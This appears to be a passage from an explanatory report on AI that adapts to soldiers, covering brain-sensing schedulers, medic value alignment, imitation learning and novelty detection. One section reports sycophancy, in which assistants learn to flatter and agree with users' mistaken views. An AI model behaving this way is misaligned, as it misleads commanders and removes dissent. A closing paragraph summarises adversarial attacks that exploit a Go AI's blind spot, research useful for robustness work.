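engagement = beta / (alpha + theta).

Beta waves are the fastest of the three, and the researchers took a high ratio as a sign of focused attention. Another gauge measured the P300, a brain response to rare sounds that matter to the listener. The scheduler played a tone before each spoken message. If the tone produced only a weak P300, the system inferred that the listener was too busy to take in the message.

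For each message, the scheduler used three of the gauges to decide whether to play it at once, play it with a more noticeable tone, show it as text, or hold it until after the mission. Afterwards it used the other two to judge whether he had understood the message, and replayed it if he apparently hadn't.

Twelve men with an average age of 24 tried the system in a video game. Each had to lead a platoon through a hostile town, shoot enemies but not his own troops, and deal with messages, sometimes with the scheduler and sometimes without. In the busy scenarios, the scheduler helped them understand the messages better and hit more of the enemies. They also took longer to reach the objective, partly because some of them stopped and waited when they heard a tone. The enemy did not hit them more often in the game, but stopping in a real street could be dangerous.

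The checking step was less precise. The men acknowledged 72.5 per cent of the messages that called for a response the first time they were played. The scheduler replayed 71.6 per cent of the messages they missed and 23.7 per cent of those they had acknowledged. At these rates, 1,000 messages would lead to 369 replays, and nearly half of those (172) would repeat a message the listener had already acknowledged. Dorneich and colleagues point out that some men may have said "Acknowledge" automatically, without listening, so some of these replays may have been useful.

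A much simpler device, without electrodes, could have replayed every message that nobody acknowledged, which would have caught all 275. Brain signals would help only with messages that need no reply, about 30 per cent of the total, and with absent-minded acknowledgements, which the experiment could not distinguish from the scheduler's own mistakes.

### Adapting to a passing state

Honeywell's scheduler belonged to a DARPA programme called Augmented Cognition. The programme's first phase tested whether instruments could detect a change in mental workload. In *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, St. John, Kobus and colleagues report on 20 gauges from 11 research groups. Participants monitored 6 to 24 aircraft on a simulated naval display, warned those that looked threatening and engaged them if necessary.

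Eleven gauges detected changes in workload, but most worked only for some people. Pupil dilation followed the number of aircraft at least moderately well in 57 per cent of participants, and two measures of blood oxygen in the brain did so in 63 and 75 per cent. Mouse clicks and the pressure on the mouse worked for everyone, but this is less impressive because someone with 24 aircraft on the screen has more to click on.

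The three gauges of bodily arousal, based on heartbeat or the skin's electrical conductance, performed worst. Two of them did not track the number of aircraft in any participant. St. John and colleagues suggest the game may have been too harmless to cause stress. On patrol, by contrast, a soldier's pulse rises with a steep hill, hot weather or fear, none of which necessarily means she has too much to think about.

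In the second phase, four industrial teams built complete systems. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) lists the teams' main results.

| Team | User | Help the system gave | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Infantry soldier | A belt that vibrated to show which way to go | 380% |
| DaimlerChrysler | Driver of an armoured vehicle | Moving information between sight and hearing, or delaying it | 108% |
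| Lockheed Martin | Coordinator of Tomahawk missiles | Holding back less urgent alerts | 642% |
| Boeing | Operator of several drones | A range of aids | 241% |

The teams can't be ranked by these numbers, which measure different things. Honeywell's is for avoiding enemy encounters, and Lockheed Martin's is for successfully assigning missiles to new targets. DaimlerChrysler had only five participants, though they drove on public roads. Honeywell reported that its gauges correctly identified periods of high demand 98 per cent of the time, but it calculated this afterwards by comparing the readings with events the researchers had written into the scenarios, and a real patrol has no script to compare them with.

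More importantly, Honeywell, DaimlerChrysler and Lockheed Martin all compared adaptive help only with no help. A belt that steers soldiers around the enemy would probably be useful even if it vibrated all the time, so the gains may not come from the brain sensors at all. Morrison and colleagues argue that with constant use, soldiers would lose their situational awareness and their mental map of the area. That fits what happens when a squad leader picks a route from a list instead of planning it. But to show that the timing mattered, the teams would have needed to compare adaptive help with constant help, or with the same amount of help at random moments.

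Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the Air Force Research Laboratory published such a comparison in 2007. Their participants operated simulated drones while a neural network used each operator's physiological signals to detect high workload and trigger help. Participants performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. Their performance improved more when the researchers fitted the criterion for help to the individual operator than when they based it on the group's average. This is stronger evidence than the larger percentages from Augmented Cognition because it separates the benefits of good timing and individual fitting from the benefit of the help itself.

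#### What a fatigue sensor is worth

Suppose a soldier has to judge from video whether people are armed. He is right 90 per cent of the time when rested and 70 per cent when tired, and he is tired 30 per cent of the time. On his own he is right in

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84 per cent of cases.

A machine that is always right 80 per cent of the time is worse than he is overall but better than he is when tired. If a perfect sensor handed the task to the machine whenever he was tired, accuracy would rise to

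0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87 per cent.

Now suppose the sensor detects tiredness 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when he is rested. His tired periods improve from 70 to 78 per cent, but his rested periods fall from 90 to 88, because the machine sometimes takes over from a better judge. Overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 85 per cent.

A seemingly good sensor raises accuracy by only one percentage point out of a possible three. At the same detection rate, it would do more harm than good if its false alarm rate rose above about 34 per cent. With the Communications Scheduler's detection rate of 71.6 per cent and false alarm rate of 23.7 per cent, accuracy would be about 84.5 per cent. Those rates are for missed messages rather than fatigue, but they come from people wearing real sensors.

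The result also depends on the soldier. A colleague who is still right 85 per cent of the time when tired would score 88.5 per cent overall when working alone, but only 85.9 per cent with the same sensor and machine. A system fitted to the average soldier would lower her accuracy, so it needs data on how tiredness affects each person as well as on who is tired. The squad could also simply ask people how long they have slept and let the tired ones rest.

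#### Sharing authority with the machine

Marathe's method is a more general version of this idea. It weights human and machine judgements by how reliable each is at that moment, which *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) calls "privileging" information.

A standard statistical method for such weighting applies when several independent judges answer a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally likely beforehand. It gives each judge a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the judge is right. The rested soldier in the example gets 2.2, the machine 1.4 and the tired soldier 0.85. When the tired soldier and the machine disagree, the machine's answer is used. But if a drone operator who is right 75 per cent of the time (weight 1.1) agrees with the tired soldier, their combined weight exceeds the machine's. The tired soldier's judgement therefore still counts, which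 it would not under simple switching.

The evidence comes mainly from simulation. In *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (R&D World, 2017), a release written by the laboratory, Marathe says the method significantly improved joint performance in a series of simulated experiments, and mentions further studies of driving, target detection and command. The release also says the framework keeps the human as the "central authority", which is hard to reconcile with Marathe's description of the human as a kind of sensor.

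Jean Vettel, a neuroscientist at the laboratory, suggested in AFCEA's *The Army's Newest Technology Is the Human Brain* that the AI might be the better final arbiter if a soldier faced a threat just after crossing several time zones. In the fatigue example, letting the AI make the final decision gains one percentage point. That may be worthwhile for sorting photographs, but it is a weak reason to take a decision about force away from the person accountable for it.

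### Adapting to skill

Skill changes slowly, so software can estimate it from a long series of results. Suppose a training program shows a soldier images of two types of vehicle. A skilled soldier names the type correctly 90 per cent of the time and an unskilled one guesses, so she is right half the time. If the program starts out thinking a new user is equally likely to be either, three correct answers in a row raise the probability that she is skilled to

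0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 85 per cent.

A single mistake then lowers it to 54 per cent. If she made that mistake because she had been awake all night, the program would start teaching her basics that she, as an expert, already knows. A good model of skill therefore has to account for her state or wait for more evidence before changing anything.

Some flight training systems try to use brain signals instead. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) includes readings from 14 people who flew five trials of increasing difficulty while software classified their workload as low or high. For seven of them, the classification was the same at all five levels. Of all 14, the software classified seven as having a high workload at the easiest level and only five at the hardest.

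Practice may explain part of this, since everyone had flown four times before reaching the hardest level. But a trainer that made flights harder after every low reading and easier after every high one would have kept raising the difficulty for five of these people and lowering it for two, apparently regardless of what they did.

Even an accurate workload reading would be an ambiguous sign of a pilot's skill. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a language-model cockpit guide that adapts to brain measurements and was designed for both novices and experts, draws on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at moderate arousal and worse with too little or too much. A low reading could therefore come from a pilot who has mastered the manoeuvre or from one who has stopped trying. An AI could tell them apart using the flight record, because only the first would still be holding the right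 altitude.

### Adapting to values and style of decision

Some decisions have no correct answer that software could learn. In battlefield triage, a medic who can't treat everyone at once has to choose whom to treat first, and experienced medics disagree. DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether an AI can make such choices as a particular person would. The programme also aims to produce a numerical score of how closely the AI's decisions match a trusted human's, which would help establish how far to trust the AI (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

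#### Setting an AI to one medic's priorities

The process starts with a series of dilemmas that measure a medic's attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- **Merit focus** is how far the medic takes into account a patient's moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far the medic favours patients from their own military unit.
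- **Personal safety** is how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay** is how far the medic would rather look for more casualties than go on treating the present ones.

Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes the next step in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. To choose a patient, the system has a language model rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute, then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the medic's profile.

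In one example, a thief and a man who tried to stop him are equally wounded. The model rates treating the man first at 0.9 for merit focus and treating the thief first at 0.1. For a medic whose own merit focus is 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the system treats the man first. For a medic at 0.2, the distances are reversed, so it treats the thief first. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates a different technique on a similar case. When users instruct a language model in words to value "moral desert" highly, it switches to treating the man who intervened, citing his greater "moral merit".

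The arithmetic method makes it easy to change users, because the model can rate the options once and the system then needs only a new profile for each medic. A replacement medic could answer the questions on arrival, whereas a planning assistant needs weeks of records to learn somebody's routes. But six attributes with seven levels each give 7⁶ = 117,649 possible profiles, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tested only 60 random ones from such a set, plus the two extremes. Earlier work had mostly kept to simpler cases. The scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, test one attribute at a time.

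#### Whether medics trust an AI that shares their priorities

McVay's team recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reports results for 64. The researchers measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched their profile, did not match it, or had no particular profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and chose which they would rather delegate to.

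When they had to choose, participants picked the matched system over the one without a profile 85 per cent of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aimed to raise this preference from 60 to 85 per cent. The attribute scores also predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated patients, which suggests that the profiles capture something real about how medics act.

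Alignment had a much smaller effect on trust. The correlation between the two was about 0.22, so alignment accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The delegation result is also less decisive than it seems, because participants had to choose one of the two systems. A medic may prefer the AI that shares her priorities but not want either to decide who gets the last unit of blood. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) likewise links shared attributes to trust and delegation.

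Britain ran trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, participants reviewed the choices of a "lead medic" and decided whether they would delegate to that person. The lead medic was an AI that either shared their priorities or didn't, and participants learned it was an AI only after the exercise. Hiding this separated the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, but it also means the trials can't show how medics would treat a system they knew to be an AI. Dstl's account doesn't include results.

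#### Values an army may not want to copy

Trust in an AI is a poor measure of whether to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person should consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as whether it shares their values. An AI with exactly the same priorities as a medic could still misread a pulse, so one with slightly different priorities but better information might save more of the patients she cares about.

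Another question is which values the AI should match. The patients have the most at stake, but they don't choose the profile. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A system that copied a medic's preference for her own unit could break this rule, and would do so more consistently than a tired person who sometimes reconsiders. In the British scenarios the injuries were comparable, so affiliation worked more like a tie-breaker. DARPA's *In the Moment* says the programme includes specialists in philosophy, law and policy. They could limit the range of each attribute, but every limit makes the AI less like the individual and more like an official policy.

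### Signals that vary between people and days

The first phase of Augmented Cognition showed that sensors that work on one person may fail on another. One person's signals also change from day to day with sleep, caffeine and electrode position. *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* concludes that without better EEG and other sensors, the programme could not make significant progress or reach operational use.

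Vettel wants to combine several signals, since any single one is ambiguous, and to build models of individuals instead of averaging across groups. The laboratory's research on this is at an early stage. Lab Manager's *Robots to Autocomplete Soldier Tasks* describes a study in which scientists mapped the connections in 30 people's brains and simulated the effects of stimulating one region. They found real differences between people, but nobody used the models to help a soldier. In another study, the laboratory recorded a driver's brain activity on a busy motorway while a passenger talked to him, to see whether the signals would predict what he remembered.

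Wilson and Russell's experiment supports using individual models, at least for desk tasks. Honeywell's team later recorded brain and heart signals from a squad leader during an Army field exercise in 2007, and classified his workload correctly more than 80 per cent of the time from EEG alone. This was a considerable technical achievement in harsh conditions, but it involved one man, and in the fatigue example a sensor of about that quality gained only one percentage point.

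AFCEA reports that the Army has since shifted its focus for such sensors from operations to training, where instructors can compare the readings with a video afterwards. This use is easier because a wrong reading wastes some of the instructor's time rather than causing a missed warning. Headset designers may do better with behaviour they can measure without interpreting brain activity, such as whether a soldier has looked at a marker or answered a call.

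### A partner whose behaviour keeps shifting

An adaptive display is hard to predict, like a partner that keeps changing roles. If the squad leader's headset hides the map whenever it classifies her as overloaded, she can't rely on the map being there, and an unexpected blank screen adds to her workload when she may already be overloaded.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared three groups of people operating two robot arms remotely: one without assistance, one with fixed assistance, and one with assistance that adapted to the operator's state. In the first task, the adaptive group reported less negative feeling than the fixed-assistance group. But people without assistance reported the least, and they also rated their mental and physical workload lower than both assisted groups did. The paper suggests that operators who don't notice when control shifts between them and the machine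 may work against the machine, tensing opposing muscles, until they get used to it.

Designers can announce each change, limit the system to a few recognisable modes, and let the user reverse a change with one movement. They can also let her turn on the help herself. She then always knows why the display has changed, but she may be too overloaded to notice that she needs help. A separate problem is how an army should approve software that keeps changing after it has passed its tests.

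### When the soldier and the system both learn

Soldiers also adapt to machines. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* reports the most encouraging experiment on mutual adaptation. Participants controlled several simulated drones on three days within a week. In one condition their physiological signals triggered help, in another they triggered the same help by hand, and in a third nobody triggered it. Performance did not differ significantly between conditions on the first two days. On the third day, participants engaged the highest proportion of targets when their physiological signals triggered the help.

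A one-day trial would have missed this benefit. *Affective Shared Autonomy* may have missed it because its sessions were too short for the system to adapt fully to each participant. But a result on a single day can't show whether the gain lasts, or what happens when the operator returns from leave.

The soldier and the AI can also adapt to each other badly. The men who stopped walking at the Communications Scheduler's tones had adapted to it, but it slowed them down. A planning assistant can reinforce a bad pattern too. Suppose a squad leader has no preference between the road and the ditch, but when hurried she accepts the top route on the list eight times out of ten. If the ditch starts at the top, after ten patrols the log shows about eight ditches and two roads. The assistant treats this as a preference for ditches, though it only reflects the order of the list, and keeps them at the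 top, where she keeps choosing them. Engineers can break the pattern by recording the order of the list and occasionally reversing it when the routes are about equally good.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled such feedback mathematically. In their simulation, a human and an AI plan a cyberattack on an air-defence network and weigh the harm to civilians. The AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

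0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*,

where *T* is the human's trust, *S* is the awareness the two share and *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. More trust gives the AI more authority, and more uncertainty takes it away. At the starting values of *S* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.35, the last two terms cancel out exactly, so any positive trust is enough to increase the AI's authority.

For the first half hour of simulated time, both partners learn and the AI's authority rises cautiously. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce that authority, and the system abruptly withdraws the authority. Maathuis and Cools assumed the values instead of measuring them in people, so the simulation shows how a partnership could fail but not how likely failure is. They also cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which structured joint learning helped people understand their partner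 but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

### Assistants that learn to please

An assistant that learns from a user's reactions may learn to agree with her. Researchers call this sycophancy. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, defines it in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) as an AI's tendency to align its output with the user's views even when those views are wrong. Civilian assistants have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company attributed this partly to the extra weight it had given users' thumbs-up ratings.

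Agreement is useful only if the assistant might have disagreed. Suppose the squad leader is 70 per cent sure that the man on the roof is armed. If an independent assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with her, her confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90 per cent.

If the assistant agrees with whatever she already believes, her confidence should stay at 70 per cent. She could not tell from this one answer which of the two assistants she was using, and might act with 90 per cent confidence either way.

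An AI that learns to agree with its user is a particular worry for armies, because rank already discourages people from contradicting a commander. A staff officer who expects a reprimand may keep quiet, and an AI that has learned from the same commander's approval would remove another source of dissent. The Dutch army is already developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, for use in wartime, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025).

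Kwik proposes better design and better training for users. A designer could keep the commander's opinion out of the question the model receives, reward the model for accuracy rather than approval, and test it by asking the same question with opposite hints about what the user believes. Training could teach officers to ask for the strongest case against a plan before revealing which plan they prefer.

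In the Moment appears to face the same objection, since it builds AI to decide as its user would. Its defenders can reply that it copies values only where there is no right answer, and that copying a medic's priorities is different from copying her mistaken belief that a patient has no pulse. Values and beliefs can be separated in a well-designed dilemma with comparable injuries, but this is harder on patrol. A squad leader who says the road is "too risky" may be expressing caution, which the assistant should respect, or a false belief about mines, which it should correct.

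### Monitoring soldiers who cannot freely refuse

All of these methods need data about the soldier, and some need data about her body. If her commander issues a headset with a heart sensor, she may not feel able to refuse it, even if the consent form allows her to. Because rank can pressure soldiers into taking part in research, US military rules keep superiors out of the sessions where researchers recruit their subordinates. That protection covers only experiments, so it ends when a prototype becomes standard equipment. The European Union's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes.

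Armies can reasonably argue that they already test soldiers' fitness, hearing and urine without asking each time, because other people's lives depend on the results. A sensor that warns of heatstroke also protects the wearer. On this view, monitoring should be judged by whether it is necessary and proportionate, since soldiers in a chain of command can rarely give real consent.

That defence is easier to make for a heatstroke alarm than for a record of who copes well under pressure, and the technology can be used for both. DaimlerChrysler's plans for armoured vehicles included reports on the crew's mental status. St. John and colleagues imagined a command system that would assign each new task to whichever operator had the most spare mental capacity. An operator who stayed calm would get more work, while one who often seemed overloaded might lose a promotion. Both would have a reason to fool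 the sensors, which would make the readings less accurate for everyone.

The enemy may want the data too. In January 2018 a public map of runs and rides from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had worn their trackers while exercising. A squad's live fatigue readings would be more valuable, since an enemy could use them to attack when the soldiers were tired.

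Engineers can limit these risks by processing the signals on the headset, deleting them after a few minutes and sending commanders nothing except an emergency alert. This works well for tracking a soldier's temporary state, because old pulse readings don't show how she is doing now. Models of her skills and values have to be kept longer, so the army would need rules on who can read them, whether she can correct them, and what happens to them when she leaves.

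## Learning from soldiers and coping with new situations

A soldier can also change what a machine does by teaching it a task. For example, a soldier with a joystick can demonstrate in a few minutes how to land a drone on the back of a truck, instead of an engineer writing rules for it. Waytowich told Osborn that his group wanted AI to learn tasks "on the fly through just interacting with us", because labelling millions of examples beforehand takes too much human effort.

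### The Cycle-of-Learning

Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, modelled machine teaching on the way people teach each other. A teacher shows the student what to do, steps in when the student goes wrong, and later only comments. The framework turns this into four stages (demonstration, intervention, evaluation and reinforcement learning), and the person has less control at each successive stage.

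In the first stage, the soldier lands the drone on the truck several times while a computer records the sensor readings and her joystick commands at each instant. The computer then trains a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands, until the policy's commands are close to hers. This method, called imitation learning, produces sensible flying quickly, but the data cover only the situations she flew through. The computer also infers a reward function from her flying, which is a formula that scores how well the task is going. Many reward functions would explain the same flying, so this inference is partly guesswork.

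In the second stage, the drone flies itself while she watches. When it drifts towards the edge of the truck, she takes over, steers it back and lets go. The computer adds her correction to the data and retrains the policy. It also treats the takeover as a sign that the preceding actions were poor. The new data come from situations the policy handles badly, but she has to watch constantly.

In the third stage she only rates the flying, for instance as good or bad, so even someone who can't fly a drone could do it. A second piece of software, the critic, learns from her ratings to predict how well each action will turn out, and the policy shifts towards actions the critic predicts will turn out well. But if the drone makes ten adjustments a second, her "bad" arrives several adjustments late, and the computer has to estimate which one she meant. Her standards may also rise as the drone improves,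 so she might rate a landing "good" on Monday and the same landing "bad" on Friday.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is practice by trial and error. The drone flies without her, and the computer scores each attempt with the reward function it has learned. A mistake in that function matters most here, because nobody is there to notice that the drone is practising the wrong thing.

The paper proposes several ways to decide when to move to the next stage. The soldier can switch when the drone reaches a set standard, or when she has no more time to give. The computer can also estimate the advantage of an action,

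*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q* is the total score it expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the score it expects from that situation in general. Once the drone's choices have a higher advantage than hers, she can step back. The paper was a proposal and tested none of these rules.

### Landing a drone after minutes of teaching

Later that year, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested the first two stages in a flight simulator. Four people taught a quadcopter to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. They trained some policies with demonstrations only, some with interventions only and some with half of each, using 4, 8, 12 or 20 practice flights. The researchers measured how often the trained policies landed successfully,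 meaning within half a metre of the platform's centre, in 100 attempts.

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Success after 8 practice flights | 54% | 74.75% |
| Success after 20 practice flights | 76.25% | 90.25% |
| Human commands recorded over 20 flights | About 2,530 | About 1,575 |

The drone took 10.5 commands a second, so the better result came from about two and a half minutes of human flying and the worse one from about four. Training on interventions alone gave the worst results, because a drone with no training flew almost at random. A standard reinforcement-learning program whose only feedback was whether each landing succeeded couldn't land after 1,000 flights. When it had to control only roll and pitch, with a steady descent set in advance, it landed every time after about 500 flights. A person's corrections evidently carry far more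 information than a report of success or failure, though a program with more frequent feedback might have closed some of the gap.

Only four people took part, and after 8 flights the standard error was about 9 percentage points for each method. Hand-written software also gave the policy the platform's position, so the drone never had to recognise the platform. Both the practice flights and the test flights began from random positions. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a drone could learn a task, and provides little evidence of what it would do in a new situation.

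The following year the group added reinforcement learning and skipped the evaluation stage. In Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues' *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), a quarter of each training batch came from human flying and the rest from the drone's own attempts. Training also kept a penalty for departing from what the person had done. In simulated landings with strong gusts, this method learned faster than an existing way of combining demonstrations and practice, though the two ended at a similar level. The gusts were also present in training, so the policy had practised with them. In a separate lunar-lander game, removing the penalty led to several sudden collapses in performance, and the average score during training fell from 262 to −106. Practice can therefore undo what a policy learned from demonstrations unless training keeps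 it close to them.

Goecks (2020) combined the project's work in a dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, but still tested landing and collision avoidance in simulation.

### Why copying fails

A policy trained to copy an expert can fail after one small mistake, because the mistake can lead to a situation the expert never demonstrated. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) saw this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* when they trained software to play Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, but the software sometimes jumped late and got stuck against it. More demonstrations didn't help, because the expert never got stuck and so never showed the software how to get free.

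Their paper also gives the mathematics. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 0 is perfect. Let *ε* be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the teacher, measured in the situations the teacher visits. The policy's total expected cost is then at most the teacher's cost plus

*εT*².

For *ε* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the added cost could be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100. The total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time.

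The square appears because there are *T* chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to *T* steps. For example, a drone that has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step and never recovers has a 63 per cent chance of slipping within 100 steps, and on average it spends about 37 of them off course. That is better than the worst case, but still very poor for a drone that copies its teacher so accurately.

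Ross and colleagues' remedy, dataset aggregation or DAgger, lets the software act and has the teacher say what she would have done in each situation it reached. The software retrains on all the answers so far, and the process repeats. The added cost is then at most about

*uεT*,

plus a constant that does not grow with *T*. Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 1, the added cost is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 100 for plain copying. If recovering from a mistake costs five steps, it is 5.

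The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the drone hits a power line, *u* can be as large as *T* and the limit returns to 100. The teacher also has to give good answers over enough rounds, and a 1 per cent error rate may be harder to reach in the messy situations the policy creates than in her tidy demonstrations. In a racing game, 15 rounds of the method produced a driver that never fell off the track, while the plain copier did not improve with more data.

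The guarantee doesn't carry over exactly to the Cycle-of-Learning, because DAgger's teacher labels every situation the policy reaches, while the soldier with the joystick only corrects those she considers bad enough to need it. But she can prevent a crash, which someone labelling a recording afterwards can't.

#### Later theory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can also keep the growth of total error proportional to *T*. This requires that training uses the logarithmic loss to measure error, the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the software applies one policy at every step, and that kind of policy can represent the teacher's behaviour. Correcting the machine as it goes then gives no better guarantee without further assumptions. However, soldiers don't fly identically every time, and Foster and colleagues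 found that growth with *T*² is unavoidable in general when the teacher is inconsistent.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports a worse result for machines that choose actions from a continuous range, as a drone does when it sets its throttle. Their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the machine is also physically unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent this in every case. The autopilot that steadied the drone in the landing experiment probably made copying easier. The paper also found that sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the problem, so a soldier teaching a drone should probably include some untidy approaches on purpose.

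### What has extended these methods

The closest successor to the full cycle comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies similar methods to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For a new task, the robot first learns from demonstrations and then works by itself, while an expert occasionally takes over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing, and its predictions are used to mark every action as better or worse than expected. The main model trains on all the marked actions, and in use it is instructed to produce those that are better than expected.

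On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. This was a large advance over the drone project, which had only reached simulation, although kitchen work and laundry are less demanding than a patrol.

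In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a person corrects a robot arm in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites the robot's program and saves the result as a reusable skill. New tasks then needed less and less human help. *BEE* (2026) uses the fact that people's corrections are consistent in some respects and variable in others. If a soldier corrects a drone's height the same way each time but nudges it sideways differently, the policy should follow her closely on height and find its own best sideways movement.

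Some newer methods need less human input. In *ESI* (2026), the teacher is an AI model that supplies decisions and corrections while the robot works. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the robot's network fixed after training and feeds it a record of its recent actions and rewards, which it uses to improve during operation. That would suit a squad with no engineers nearby, but patrols have no built-in measure of success, so something would still have to provide the rewards.

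### Kinds of novelty

A machine facing something new must first detect that its training no longer fits. It can then ask a person, fall back on a safe action such as hovering, or work out a new plan. Detection is hard because new situations are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a drone's decisions involve something new, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of familiar situations. In 1,000 decisions, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If every alarm led to a question for the squad leader, nearly three quarters of the 67 questions would be needless, and the leader would probably stop reading them. In 2018, Goecks and colleagues planned to let their drone stop and ask when its confidence was low, but they had not yet built this.

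#### New terrain and weather

Adaptation to new physical conditions has the best evidence, because the laws of physics stay the same and the machine can detect the change at once. In 2022, Michael O'Connell and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology trained a drone's controller on 12 minutes of flight data. In flight, the controller kept re-estimating the wind's force on the drone and coped with winds of about 12 metres a second, stronger than any in its training. In 2021, Antonio Loquercio and colleagues in Zurich trained a drone entirely in simulation, then flew it fast through real forests, snow and a collapsed building.

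Both systems had a clear measure of error, the gap between where the drone was and where it should have been. When fog hides a wire, the drone has no such error to measure until it hits the wire, so slowing down or turning back is safer than trying to adapt.

#### New objects

An ordinary image classifier must divide its confidence among the types it knows. If it has learned only tanks, trucks and cars, it may label a quad bike a car with 90 per cent confidence, because the bike looks even less like the other two. Designers can add an "unknown" category or measure how far an image lies from the training data, but both methods need a threshold and bring back the problem of false alarms.

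Large pretrained models have made this less of a problem for everyday things, because they are trained on pictures and text covering an enormous range of objects. They can also use a description of something they were never trained to handle. On a patrol, working out what an object means is often harder than identifying it. A model may correctly identify a water tank on a roof but miss that a villager moved it there that morning to hide behind. If there is time, it should ask the squad leader.

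#### New rules

DARPA's SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) programme, announced in 2019, studied this kind of novelty most directly. Its manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of chess rules that change mid-game, so that rooks move like bishops or the aim becomes capturing pawns. Some teams invented changes, and others built software that had to face them without warning. The software played many rounds of a game, and at some point the testers altered the game. They scored whether the software noticed the change, how often it raised false alarms and how well its performance recovered.

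In 2023, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues showed how a program can cope with new situations. Their program balanced a pole on a moving cart, using an explicit model of the physics to plan. When the pole stopped moving as predicted, the program searched through possible changes to its model until the predictions fitted again, then planned with the repaired version. It adapted very quickly, and a person could read the changes it had made to the model. But it could alter only the parts of the model that engineers had listed in advance, so it could detect a change in gravity but not a change in the goal of the game.

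A machine's sensors usually can't detect changes to a soldier's rules. If headquarters forbids flights over a mosque from noon, for example, a person has to tell the machine, and the machine has to follow the new instruction even where it contradicts thousands of training examples.

#### An enemy who deceives on purpose

An enemy looks for the situations a machine handles worst, so the machine's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will fare. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games. It was generally a poor player, but it had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged, and human players could learn to exploit the same weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences. Some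 stopped the known attack, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

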